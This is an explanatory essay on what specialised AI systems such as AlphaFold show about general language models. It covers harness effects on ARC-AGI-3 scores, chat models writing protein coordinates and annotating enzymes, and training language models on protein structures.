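# What Specialised AI Systems Show About General-Purpose Language Models

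## Specialised systems, language models and the hybrids between them

Developers build and train a specialised AI system for a single kind of input and output. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best-known example, and chess engines are an older one. A general-purpose language model (a general model, for short) learns mainly from text and code, and people use it for many tasks by giving it instructions. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples.

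People often draw conclusions about general-purpose language models from specialised systems. Forecasters cite AlphaFold when they describe what general models will do for medicine, and sceptics cite chess computers when they doubt that general models are getting anywhere. Some of these inferences are sound, but identifying them requires comparing the systems' inputs, outputs and training data.

### Three kinds of system

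AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable the placement of each amino acid is. Users cannot ask it to do anything else. *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023) explains that its basic training data were some 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured since the 1970s.

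GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a general model. It responds to instructions with text, which may be an essay, a computer program or a command to other software. Developers train such models to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code, then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Users can combine tasks freely. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. No evaluator can test every combination, so any statement about what a general model can do is based on a sample of them.

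A hybrid combines a model that proposes answers with another component that checks, scores or completes them. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes short computer programs, and a scoring program runs them and keeps the best. FunSearch takes a problem and a way of scoring solutions, and returns a program. The language model learned from text and code, but people wrote the scoring program by hand rather than training it. The scoring program is a verifier, a program that judges a proposed answer without relying on the model that proposed it.

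### Naming the system exactly

Capability evidence is a result showing that a stated system did a stated task under stated conditions. If any of the three is missing, the result is hard to use. Burden's notation makes the first two explicit. A task consists of instances, each written μ. A system π produces a response R(π, μ), and its performance is the expected value of that response:

ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]

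For a maze, R might be 1 if the system escapes within the time limit and 0 otherwise, so that ψ is the success rate. π stands for the whole system that attempts the maze. For a general model, this includes the harness, meaning the tools, memory and control loop that testers or users place around the model, so the same model in a new harness counts as a new π.

The launch of Astra on 3 September 2026 showed how much a model's harness can affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports runs in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning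 between requests and compress long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both figures are correct. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter measures how well one model does with the setup its maker intended. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had run in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large jump from Sol's score.

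TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction, because the harness and the model inside it both made a large difference. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described applying much the same two settings to Sol. Sol's scores tripled, and it solved all six levels of one game. But its scores had started low, and tripling them still left them far below 99.9%.

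ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run its own code. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, a combat solver and a script that compared its predictions with what the game returned. This setup is close to a hybrid, although the model wrote the checking script itself. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

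### What a success can establish

When a system succeeds at a task, people often make two claims together. The solvability claim is that some learned system can do the task. The attribution claim is that a particular model or component has the ability that the result shows.

AlphaFold showed that a program can predict most protein structures accurately from the sequence and existing databases, which a biologist could reasonably have doubted before 2020. If another system now fails at the same task, the task's difficulty is no longer a sufficient explanation, and researchers have to look at that system's training, design or test conditions. AlphaFold's success doesn't show whether a chat model can predict structures, because no chat model was involved.

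Success is harder to attribute in a hybrid system. If a language model writes thousands of programs and a scorer keeps one, both contributed to the result, and crediting the language model alone is a guess. Researchers can test such guesses by ablation, which means removing or replacing one component to see how much the result depended on it. Running Astra in two harnesses is a rough ablation of the harness.

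The word "transfer" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings here. People use evidence transfer when they infer what one system can do from what another system did. Skill transfer happens within a single model when training on one task improves its performance on another. Nielsen gives an example of skill transfer that he labels as gossip. Informed people suspected that ChatGPT wrote better code than GitHub Copilot, a specialised coding tool, because it had also trained on a great deal of ordinary text. People have long disagreed about how much skill transfer to expect. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, took the existence of a whole research field devoted to it as a sign that machine "learning" differs from human learning.

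Strong skill transfer would make a general model's score on one task better evidence about its performance on another. It would not strengthen an inference from AlphaFold to ChatGPT, since training one did not train the other. Evidence transfer between unlike systems is also difficult because a test that is valid for one kind of subject may measure something else, or nothing, in another. Burden gives the example of a written intelligence test that may work well on people, but on which a dog would score zero, partly because dogs cannot read.

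### Those who carry the evidence across

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), predicts that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the AI he has in mind resembles today's language models. He cites AlphaFold in answer to sceptical biologists, who hold that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more of it or make it better. He notes that AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, another specialised DeepMind system for proteins, did far better than humans had despite decades of careful physics modelling. He calls this a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain".

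This is a strong argument for solvability, because existing biological data held more information than experts had managed to extract, and a learned system extracted it. The forecast, however, concerns a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments and invents new methods. Amodei insists that he does not mean a tool for analysing data, which is what AlphaFold is. He bases the larger claim on other premises, whose strength does not depend on AlphaFold. For instance, he argues that the same few researchers make major discoveries repeatedly, and that some 25 years passed before anyone turned CRISPR, a known part of the bacterial immune system, into a tool for editing genes.

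Nielsen, who treats AlphaFold as a prototype for AI across science, expects large models that train on text, images, code and genetic data to overtake special-purpose systems gradually, much as language models overtook many specialised language programs. He thinks what these models learn in one field will help them in neighbouring fields with poorer data. He calls this "merely a story and an intuition", but it can be tested, because it implies that a general model will eventually match a specialised one at the specialised one's own task.

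### Those who object

The first of the four fallacies Mitchell lists is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any impressive result counts as progress towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The strongest form of the argument is that the obstacle to general intelligence has always been common sense, and that a system can become superb at a narrow task without facing that obstacle.

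Later events support one of her examples more than the other. Observers hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as a first step, and it led to little outside board games. But she also cites a description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a "step toward general intelligence", and later models in that series can work out the rules of games they have never seen. The monkey analogy is a good warning against counting every advance as progress toward general intelligence, but it gives no way to tell, at the time, which advances will lead further.

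In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the engineer François Chollet (2019) explains why it is tempting to infer general ability from skill at one task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn other things. A machine can reach the same level without that ability, because its developers can supply the skill through built-in knowledge, as with Deep Blue, or through training data. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one on record and repeats the action stored there. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game but would have almost no ability to cope with anything new. He concludes that high skill at a known task is weak evidence of generality unless the evaluation also controls for prior knowledge, experience and how far the test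 departs from both.

His practical example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of it being opened to the public, people well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, accepts that data and prior knowledge can inflate skill, but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiently.

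Two later findings complicate Chollet's account of skill gained from training data or built-in knowledge. OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2, still performed slightly better than the original 2018 AlphaFold when it was retrained on 1,000 structures instead of 170,000, according to Nielsen. A specialised system can therefore generalise considerably within its own domain, helped by its built-in design, and still be useless outside it. The second finding comes from ARC-AGI-3, which descends from a benchmark that Chollet proposed in the 2019 paper to measure learning separately from skill gained in these ways. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The action count includes experience within the game but not what Astra learned in training, so the result only partly answers Chollet. ARC Prize declines to call Astra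 a general intelligence because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI Snake Oil* that the word "AI" causes confusion because it covers very different technologies. They imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for cars, bicycles and spacecraft, so when engineers make a breakthrough in rocketry, people ring their vehicle dealer to ask about faster models. Their real example is ChatGPT and the software banks use to assess loan applicants, and they are plainly right that those two are unlike. AlphaFold and ChatGPT have more in common. Both are deep neural networks, and part of AlphaFold's training consisted of filling in hidden amino acids in a sequence, much as a language model fills in missing words. The two are more like cars and bicycles, which might both benefit from a better battery. The objection therefore defeats inferences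 that rest on the shared word, but not those that rest on a shared method.

### AlphaFold as evidence for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also apply evidence from specialised systems to general-purpose ones, but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that AlphaFold shows the advantage of concentrating on one task, and they expect a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry to do worse at each than a specialist. They see no conflict with the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods which exploit human expertise. On this view, developers may need to know less and less about proteins and still gain from training a system on proteins alone.

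Goldfeder and colleagues base their case partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no algorithm does better than any other on average across all possible problems. Chollet had already pointed out that the theorem weights all these problems equally, while the problems that arise in this universe are nothing like an equal sample. Goldfeder and colleagues have better support in negative transfer, the finding that tasks in one network can compete for capacity and harm each other. They still allow an exception for a general system that specialises internally, for example by routing different requests to different parts of itself. This exception is fairly broad, because some large language models already work this way.

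A claim from an online forum falls between the camps. It holds that a performance by current AI can have at most two of three qualities: being interesting (new and useful), superhuman, and general, in the sense of reflecting an understanding that applies across domains. AlphaFold's outputs are interesting and superhuman but not general. A chat model that instantly writes a poem in which every word begins with "m" is superhuman and weakly general but not interesting. The claim fits the systems that people usually compare. A general model that produced important new mathematics would seem to be a counterexample, and OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved longstanding open problems, among them the cycle double cover conjecture. It is hard to decide whether such a proof counts as general, because the claim includes no test for understanding that applies across domains.

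## AlphaFold, and chat models asked to fold proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply, but measuring its shape may take months in a laboratory, so researchers have tried for decades to compute the shape from the sequence.

DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), which divides earlier attempts to predict protein structure into two approaches. One simulated the physical forces within the molecule, which took too much computation even for proteins of moderate size. The other drew on evolution, and *Starting at Go* explains its central idea, that residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even when they are far apart in the chain. For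 example, if a mutation makes one residue bulkier, another mutation that shrinks its neighbour can restore the fit. Comparing versions of a protein from many species therefore gives clues about which residues touch, and AlphaFold 2 extracts much more from these clues than earlier programs did.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for sequences related to the one it has to fold. It lines them up in a multiple sequence alignment, a grid with one row per sequence and one column per position in the protein. *Exploiting Structural Modelling Tools to Explore Host-Translocated Effector Proteins* describes a second grid, with a row and a column for every residue, where each cell holds information about one pair of residues. The program can also use templates, which are measured structures of related proteins.

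Both grids then pass through the Evoformer, a stack of attention layers. An attention layer updates each item by mixing in information from other items, using weights the network computes from the items. *VHH Structural Modelling Approaches* points out that information also flows between the two grids. If two columns of the alignment vary together, the network can raise its estimate of how likely the corresponding residues are to be close. Operations called triangle updates help keep these estimates consistent. For instance, if residue A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.

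A structure module turns the result into coordinates for the atoms. AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back in and refines it over three cycles, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

AlphaFold also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which is a prediction of its LDDT. LDDT measures how well a predicted structure reproduces the distances between nearby atoms in the measured structure. The network learns to predict LDDT during training, when the measured structure is available, and can then do so for proteins that nobody has measured. Users can see from pLDDT which parts of a prediction they can rely on, although it is not an independent check, because the same network produces both the structure and the score.

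### The CASP14 result

CASP is a protein structure prediction competition held every two years. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that the organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Entrants therefore cannot look up the answers, and they usually have three weeks to respond. Most targets are harder than a typical new structure.

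The main measure, GDT_TS, is roughly the percentage of residues that a prediction places close to their measured positions. *Exploiting Structural Modelling Tools* reports that AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.1 at CASP14 in 2020, while the best result at the previous CASP was 65.7. *Where to From Here?* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about 70% of targets, a level comparable to experimental accuracy.

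*Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives AlphaFold 2 a total of 244.0 points, against 92.1 for the runner-up. It describes the points as summed GDT_TS, but a sum over dozens of targets would run into the thousands. The points are probably z-scores, which measure how far an entrant finished above the average. Either way, AlphaFold 2 won a blind test by a wide margin, which is unusually strong evidence of capability.

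### What a plainer network can do

AlphaFold 2 and general-purpose chat models both rely on attention layers. AlphaFold's success would be encouraging evidence about chat models if those layers were the main reason for it, but much weaker evidence if the sequence alignment, the triangle updates or the training data mattered more.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, tested part of this. Working at Apple, they built a folding model from standard transformer blocks, the kind of attention-based layer that general models use. SimpleFold has no alignment, no grid of residue pairs and no triangle updates. It learns by flow matching, a method that image generators also use. Training blends a known structure x with random noise ε:

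x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

The blend is pure noise at t = 0 and the finished structure at t = 1. The network receives the blend and the protein's sequence and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the structure. To fold a new protein, SimpleFold starts with atoms in random positions and moves them in small steps along the predicted directions.

Wang and colleagues compared it with other systems by TM-score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a predicted shape matches the measured one. For a protein with L residues,

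TM = max (1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (d_i/d_0)²)

Here d_i is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of residue i, and d_0 is a scale that depends on the protein's length. The maximum is over all ways of laying one structure on top of the other. A residue in exactly the right place adds 1 to the sum, a residue at distance d_0 adds a half, and a distant one adds almost nothing. A score above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right.

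On CAMEO22, a set of 183 proteins, the largest SimpleFold averaged 0.837 and AlphaFold 2 0.863. The gap was wider on 70 harder proteins from CASP14, where SimpleFold averaged 0.720 and AlphaFold 2 0.845. ESMFold, a folding program from Meta, is a more informative comparison for architecture because, like SimpleFold, it uses no alignment, but it keeps the grid of residue pairs. It averaged 0.701 on the CASP14 proteins, slightly below SimpleFold, so the specialised layers are not necessary for folding at about that level of accuracy.

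SimpleFold still depends heavily on specialised systems for its input and training data. It receives each sequence through ESM2, a protein language model. ESM2's method resembles that of a general model, but it learned from amino-acid sequences rather than ordinary text, so it is a specialised system. The largest SimpleFold trained on almost 9 million structures, of which experimenters had measured only about 160,000. The rest were predictions by AlphaFold and ESMFold, and Wang and colleagues used confidence scores to select the better ones.

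| Ingredient | AlphaFold 2 | SimpleFold | Chat model without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning to fill in missing symbols | Part of its training | In ESM2 | Most of its training, mainly on text and code |
| Alignment of related sequences | Yes | No | No |
| Residue-pair grid and triangle updates | Yes | No | No |
| Structures in training | About 170,000 measured, plus some predictions | About 160,000 measured and over 8 million predicted | Unknown |
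| Output | Coordinates for the whole protein together | Coordinates for the whole protein together | Text, one piece after another |
| Confidence | A trained score for each residue | A trained score for each residue | Whatever the model writes |

Wang and colleagues showed that a plain network can fold proteins well when its training data includes millions of structures predicted by more elaborate networks. It is less clear that a plain network could do so without them. The scores of a mid-sized version of their network, SimpleFold, tended to rise as they added predicted structures to the measured ones in its training data. OpenFold, which uses AlphaFold's built-in design, generalised well from 1,000 structures. This suggests that the design partly makes up for a lack of data. A chat model also has attention layers, but may lack both AlphaFold's design and the structural data.

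### Four chat models write coordinates

*Technical Report I* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) tested chat models on protein folding. The report introduces Calpha, a project that trains a language model to produce protein structures, with some loss of general ability. For comparison, the team gave four commercial chat models a protein sequence and asked for a file with the position of every alpha carbon. Each residue has one alpha carbon, so these atoms trace the path of the chain.

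The test used 180 proteins and protein domains of up to 300 residues, 60 from each of three collections. FoldBench-334 contains chains released between January 2023 and October 2024, CASP16 comes from a later round of the competition, and CAMEO-2025 contains structures released in early 2025. Every model received the same English prompt and had no tools. The models returned readable files for 707 of the 720 requests, and Liu and colleagues scored the other 13 as zero.

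| Mean TM-score | CASP16 | FoldBench-334 | CAMEO-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 0.750 | 0.841 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.198 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.196 | 0.213 | 0.196 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.187 | 0.197 | 0.162 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.178 | 0.158 | 0.147 |
| Random walk | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.138 |

The random walk is a chain of realistically spaced points that wanders without regard to the sequence. All four chat models beat it slightly on average, but they scored far below ESMFold. Their margin over the random walk may not reflect any knowledge of the particular proteins, because a compact chain with a few helices would probably score better than a wandering one, whatever the sequence. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by asking for the structures of shuffled sequences, but they report no such control.

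The chat models don't seem to have reproduced memorised structures either. On the full CAMEO-2025 set, copying the most similar structure from a large database of known and predicted ones gives a mean score of 0.844, so a model that could reproduce related structures from memory would do well there. Yet three of the four models had their lowest score on that set, and the fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, tied its lowest.

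These scores come from one fixed prompt, default reasoning settings and one answer per protein. We can infer little from them about what better elicitation would achieve, where elicitation means the prompting, tools, samples and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Liu and colleagues could have supplied an alignment, asked the models to predict helices before placing atoms, or let them write a program to do the geometry. They also did not let the models call AlphaFold, which research agents can do. The scores are good evidence that these models cannot fold proteins when simply asked to, but weaker evidence about the models' limits.

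One possible explanation is that a chat model encodes something about a protein's shape but cannot express it as hundreds of consistent coordinates. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues bears on this, although it used a much smaller model, the open general model Qwen3.5-9B, before they gave it any protein training. They trained a small SimpleFold network to predict structures from the model's internal states, instead of asking the model to write coordinates. The mean TM-score on FoldBench-334 was 0.347, compared with 0.346 when the same network received only the letters of the sequence and 0.789 when it received ESM2's features.

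Qwen's internal states therefore added nothing useful to the letters, and difficulty writing coordinates cannot explain that. Larger models may differ, but outside researchers can't run this experiment on GPT or Claude because the companies do not release the internal states. The small network also scored higher with the letters alone than any chat model did, probably because it had already learned what proteins look like.

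### Chat models that annotate proteins

A few days later, *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) reported much better results on other tasks. Mungall and Joachimiak, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, studied annotation, which means recording what a protein does and which parts of it matter. They tested Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Neon and the older Claude Opus 4.6.

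One test used enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. An enzyme often depends on a few amino acids, called catalytic residues, and changing one can stop the enzyme working while leaving its overall shape intact. Mungall and Joachimiak took 20 kinases, which are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, and made two altered versions of each. One version had a catalytic aspartate replaced, and the other had a replacement for a lysine that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate. They also changed an active-site residue in 20 other enzymes. The models had to list the catalytic residues, point out any that were missing and judge whether the protein was active.

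Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon labelled all 20 original kinases active and none of the 20 aspartate mutants. A model could achieve this by rejecting any sequence that looked altered, so the researchers also made decoys. Each decoy had the same type of substitution as a catalytic mutant of the same protein, but at a position with no known function. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both labelled all 58 decoys active. Of the 58 matching catalytic mutants, Fable 5.2 labelled 3 active and Opus 5.5 labelled 8. Neither model could have done this by recognising the protein and repeating its usual description, because the mutant and the decoy each differ from the original by only one residue.

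Mungall and Joachimiak did not run the decoy control for Neon, and they chose decoy positions away from several well-known conserved regions, so the models may still react to harmless changes in those regions. They also did not measure activity in a laboratory and assumed that the catalytic mutants were inactive, which is likely but not certain.

In other tests, the models had to find domains, which are recognisable units that recur across many proteins, and predict structural features. The table counts results across the tests. For Opus 4.6, it uses results at high effort for every test except the next-residue test, discussed below.

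| Result | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Neon | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted catalytic residue reported | 57 of 60 | 47 of 60 | 47 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Proteins with a correct domain family | 39 of 45 | 35 of 45 | 20 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Shuffled sequences given a domain | 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 28 of 60 |
| Secondary structure correct | 76% | 73% | 69% | 54% |
| Long-range contacts correct | 37% | 19% | 28% | 8% |
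| Next residue, real sequence | 41% | 19% | 9% | 5% |
| Next residue, shuffled sequence | 12% | 7% | 10% | 7% |

Shuffling a sequence keeps the same amino acids but puts them in a random order, which destroys the domains. The three newer models almost never reported a domain in a shuffled sequence, so they were not just guessing from the overall composition. Opus 4.6 reported domains in nearly half of the shuffled sequences. It detected 18 of the 20 aspartate substitutions but only 1 of the 20 lysine substitutions, even though it recorded far more reasoning than the other Claude models.

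The structural figures come from 12 proteins whose structures were released from August 2026 onwards, with no close relative among the structures released before June. Secondary structure is the local arrangement of the chain into helices and strands, and giving the same answer every time would score at most 57%. For long-range contacts, the models had to list 20 pairs of residues that are at least 24 positions apart in the chain but within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in the folded protein. Random pairs would be right about 2% of the time. All three newer models did far better than that on these contacts, which are part of what a folding program has to get right.

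The averages cover 12 proteins, and results varied widely among them. Fable 5.2 got 18 of 19 scorable contacts right in a human kinase domain and none in two other proteins. The researchers ran neither AlphaFold nor ESMFold on the same set, so it is unknown how far 37% falls below a specialised system's score.

Some Claude runs may also have had outside help. The Claude calls went through a command-line program that adds material to each prompt, and its original settings may have let in extra context or connections to other tools. The domain and contact figures for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 come only from runs with those settings. The decoy results are more reliable because a revised setup kept connector tools out. Neon's contact score of 28% is also more reliable because it came from direct requests with no tools attached. Even without the Claude contact scores, a general model predicted contacts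 well above chance.

### Recall, and what the models learned from

Some of this success could be recall of published work. When Mungall and Joachimiak gave the models 20 proteins that a database names as inactive kinases, the three newer models labelled 18, 18 and 19 of them inactive. But in nearly all those answers, the model's name for the protein already included "inactive" or "pseudokinase". For at least two of the 20, the models agreed with the database's label even though a published experiment had found kinase activity.

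The three newer models did not, however, copy the database entry for the enzyme YrfG. UniProt lists its key catalytic residue at position 9, but all three put it at position 16. Mungall and Joachimiak aligned YrfG with seven related enzymes whose catalytic residue has experimental support, and all seven matched position 16. The models may still have recalled facts about the wider family.

*LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses proteins first released after 1 January 2025, which is meant to limit how often models can recall answers from their training data. It has 12 kinds of multiple-choice question, such as which reaction a protein catalyses or where in the cell it is found. GPT-5 answered 61% correctly. Three language models adapted to proteins scored between 23% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

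Rong and colleagues' comparison of general and specialised models partly measured how well the models follow instructions. They conclude that general models perform better, but two of the three protein models almost never answered in the required format. Giving the third, EvoLlama, a single worked example raised its score from 24% to 30% and almost eliminated its formatting errors. The results also don't apply to AlphaFold, which cannot answer multiple-choice questions.

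On five of the 12 tasks, Rong and colleagues compared the new proteins with proteins released in 2020. GPT-5 scored 67% on the older proteins and 38% on the new ones. On the task of choosing an enzyme's official classification number, its score fell from 66% to 24%, about the level of guessing. Recall probably explains part of the drop, but the comparison exaggerates the drop because the researchers chose the five tasks on which models had done worst with the new proteins. Models were therefore likely to score somewhat higher on any other set. Newly described proteins may also be harder.

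Next-residue prediction tests more directly whether a general model has learned protein sequences. The model receives the start of a sequence and has to continue it. Mungall and Joachimiak report that Xinming Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen ran this test in November 2026 on proteins from little-studied families. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 predicted the next residue correctly much more often in real sequences than in shuffled ones, and performed comparably to dedicated protein language models. Tu and Chen found a smaller difference in earlier Claude models, and little or none in the models they tried from other companies.

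Tu and Chen titled their post "Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale". This is a reasonable explanation, but the test cannot confirm it, and Mungall and Joachimiak draw no conclusion about training. When Mungall and Joachimiak repeated the test on a subset of the questions, they also found an advantage for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, though with lower accuracy. Fable 5.2 got 41% right, compared with the 59% Tu and Chen had reported on the same questions. Neon and Opus 4.6 had no measurable advantage, but they ran only at low effort.

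If the title is right, some of Claude's results on proteins depend on extra protein data rather than on general reasoning, and other general models may not match them. Neon's results complicate this explanation, because it had no measurable advantage in predicting residues but did well on contacts and catalytic mutants. It may have reached those answers by reasoning at length from what it learned about protein families. On the structural test, it used a median of almost 18,000 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, compared with about 3,000 for Fable 5.2. The comparison is rough because the two companies count tokens differently.

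PG-LLM, a benchmark by Rohit Arora and colleagues, compares general models with good specialised systems. According to Mungall and Joachimiak, each of its 276 tasks gave 13 general models a protein's normal sequence, a description of a laboratory measurement and a list of altered sequences to rank. The models had no tools, alignments or structures. The best general model beat most specialised predictors that use only the sequence, but scored below the leading specialised predictor. General models were competitive with specialised systems on this task, but not when Liu and colleagues asked them for coordinates.

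### How both results can hold

Both main studies tested Claude Opus 5.5, so their different results do not come only from using different models. It scored about 0.2 when it had to write structures, while in the other study 19% of the long-range contacts it listed were correct. The effort settings and proteins differed, but the scores are compatible, because 19% is around ten times the chance rate and yet about four in five of the listed contacts were wrong.

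The contact task is also much easier. A protein of 200 residues has more than 15,000 pairs that are at least 24 positions apart. If 2% of them are in contact, about 300 pairs are correct answers, and the model has to name only 20. It can choose the ones suggested by a familiar protein family or a recognisable pattern. To give a full set of coordinates, the model must place every residue, which sets the distance between every pair.

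The form of the output probably adds to the difficulty. SimpleFold adjusts all the atoms together over many small steps, and AlphaFold 2 refines its whole prediction in cycles. A chat model writes coordinates one after another and cannot go back to move an earlier residue, so an early error can shift everything after it. Reasoning before it answers may help, but planning 200 positions in text is laborious. Researchers could test this explanation by passing a chat model's predicted contacts to a separate program that builds a shape from them. If the shapes were good, the output form would be the main obstacle. Otherwise, the model would lack enough information about the protein.

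Judging catalytic residues requires no geometry. Kinases share short sequence patterns that textbooks and papers describe, and these patterns include the aspartate that the researchers replaced. A model that has learned them can find the right place in the sequence and detect that the expected letter is missing. Published text contains a lot of this kind of knowledge but rarely gives the coordinates of an unfamiliar protein.

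### Why "understands proteins" is too coarse

A general model's success or failure on one protein task does not reliably predict how it will do on others, so neither the decoy results nor the folding scores alone can show whether such models understand proteins. For NosH, an enzyme made almost entirely of helices, Fable 5.2 got 82% of the secondary structure right, although answering "helix" throughout would have scored 87%. None of the model's scorable contacts was correct, and it assigned the protein to the wrong family. For the regulator MrtR, Opus 5.5 named the function correctly but got only 4 of 20 contacts right.

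Estimating confidence is another separate ability. AlphaFold 2 and SimpleFold are trained to produce a confidence score, which tends to be lower where their predictions are poor. SimpleFold's score had a correlation of 0.77 with actual accuracy. Mungall and Joachimiak found that the chat models stated wrong annotations as confidently as correct ones. For example, Fable 5.2 named the correct catalytic residue in one enzyme, but when the researchers changed that residue, it named the one next to it as catalytic and declared the enzyme active. Biologists who are used to AlphaFold's confidence scores therefore can't rely on a chat model's tone in the same way.

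The broad claim also fails for AlphaFold. Mungall and Joachimiak estimate from earlier surveys that 5% to 15% of proteins in enzyme families are pseudoenzymes, which have kept an enzyme's fold but lost its activity. Even if AlphaFold predicted the shape of such a protein perfectly, a biologist would still need to examine its catalytic residues to suspect that it no longer works as an enzyme.

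## Language models trained on protein structures

Two projects trained the open general model Qwen3.5-9B on protein structures, and several researchers, including Yong Liu and Zhanpeng Shi, worked on both. Calpha is an attempt to teach the model to fold proteins. Fold2Reason tests whether learning about protein shapes improves the model at tasks unrelated to proteins. Before any protein training, the model's internal states gave a folding network no useful information beyond the letters of the protein sequence.

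The two projects had opposite effects on general ability. After Calpha's training, the model's accuracy on a general test fell by 7 percentage points, while Fold2Reason's average over ten general benchmarks rose by 3.

### Folding through a language model

Calpha joins three existing networks. ESM2, the protein language model, computes features for each residue, and a small adapter adds them to Qwen's representation of the corresponding amino-acid letter. Qwen answers questions about the protein in text. If the user asks for a structure, it outputs a special marker that starts SimpleFold, Apple's folding network.

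In Calpha, SimpleFold uses Qwen's internal states at the residue positions instead of ESM2's features, so all its information about the protein comes through Qwen. Liu and colleagues chose this design because they eventually want what Qwen has read or worked out in language to influence the structure. They have not yet tested whether it does.

In the first of two training stages, the team updated all of Qwen's roughly 9 billion weights on 2 billion tokens. Three quarters of the language data consisted of protein tasks, such as predicting contacts or proposing a sequence for a given structure, and the rest was general text and reasoning. During this stage, the team also trained a small version of SimpleFold to predict protein structures from Qwen's internal states, using 84,658 chains from the public archive of protein structures. In the second stage, the team froze Qwen, replaced the small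 SimpleFold with a frozen version that has 3 billion weights, and trained only a connector of 8.4 million weights between the two models.

The natural baseline passes ESM2's features directly to SimpleFold. The table gives mean TM-scores on the full versions of the three protein collections.

| Mean TM-score | FoldBench-334 | CASP16 | CAMEO-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calpha | 0.808 | 0.635 | 0.900 |
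| ESM2 straight to SimpleFold | 0.822 | 0.682 | 0.917 |
| ESMFold | 0.869 | 0.762 | 0.905 |
| Calpha minus baseline, 100–299 residues | +0.004 | −0.008 | 0.000 |
| Calpha minus baseline, 300–600 residues | −0.044 | −0.160 | −0.025 |

Calpha predicts protein structures far better than the chat models that wrote coordinates as text, which scored about 0.2. It roughly matches the baseline on chains of 100 to 299 residues and does worse on longer ones. On CASP16, it beat the baseline on only one of the 34 entries with 300 to 600 residues.

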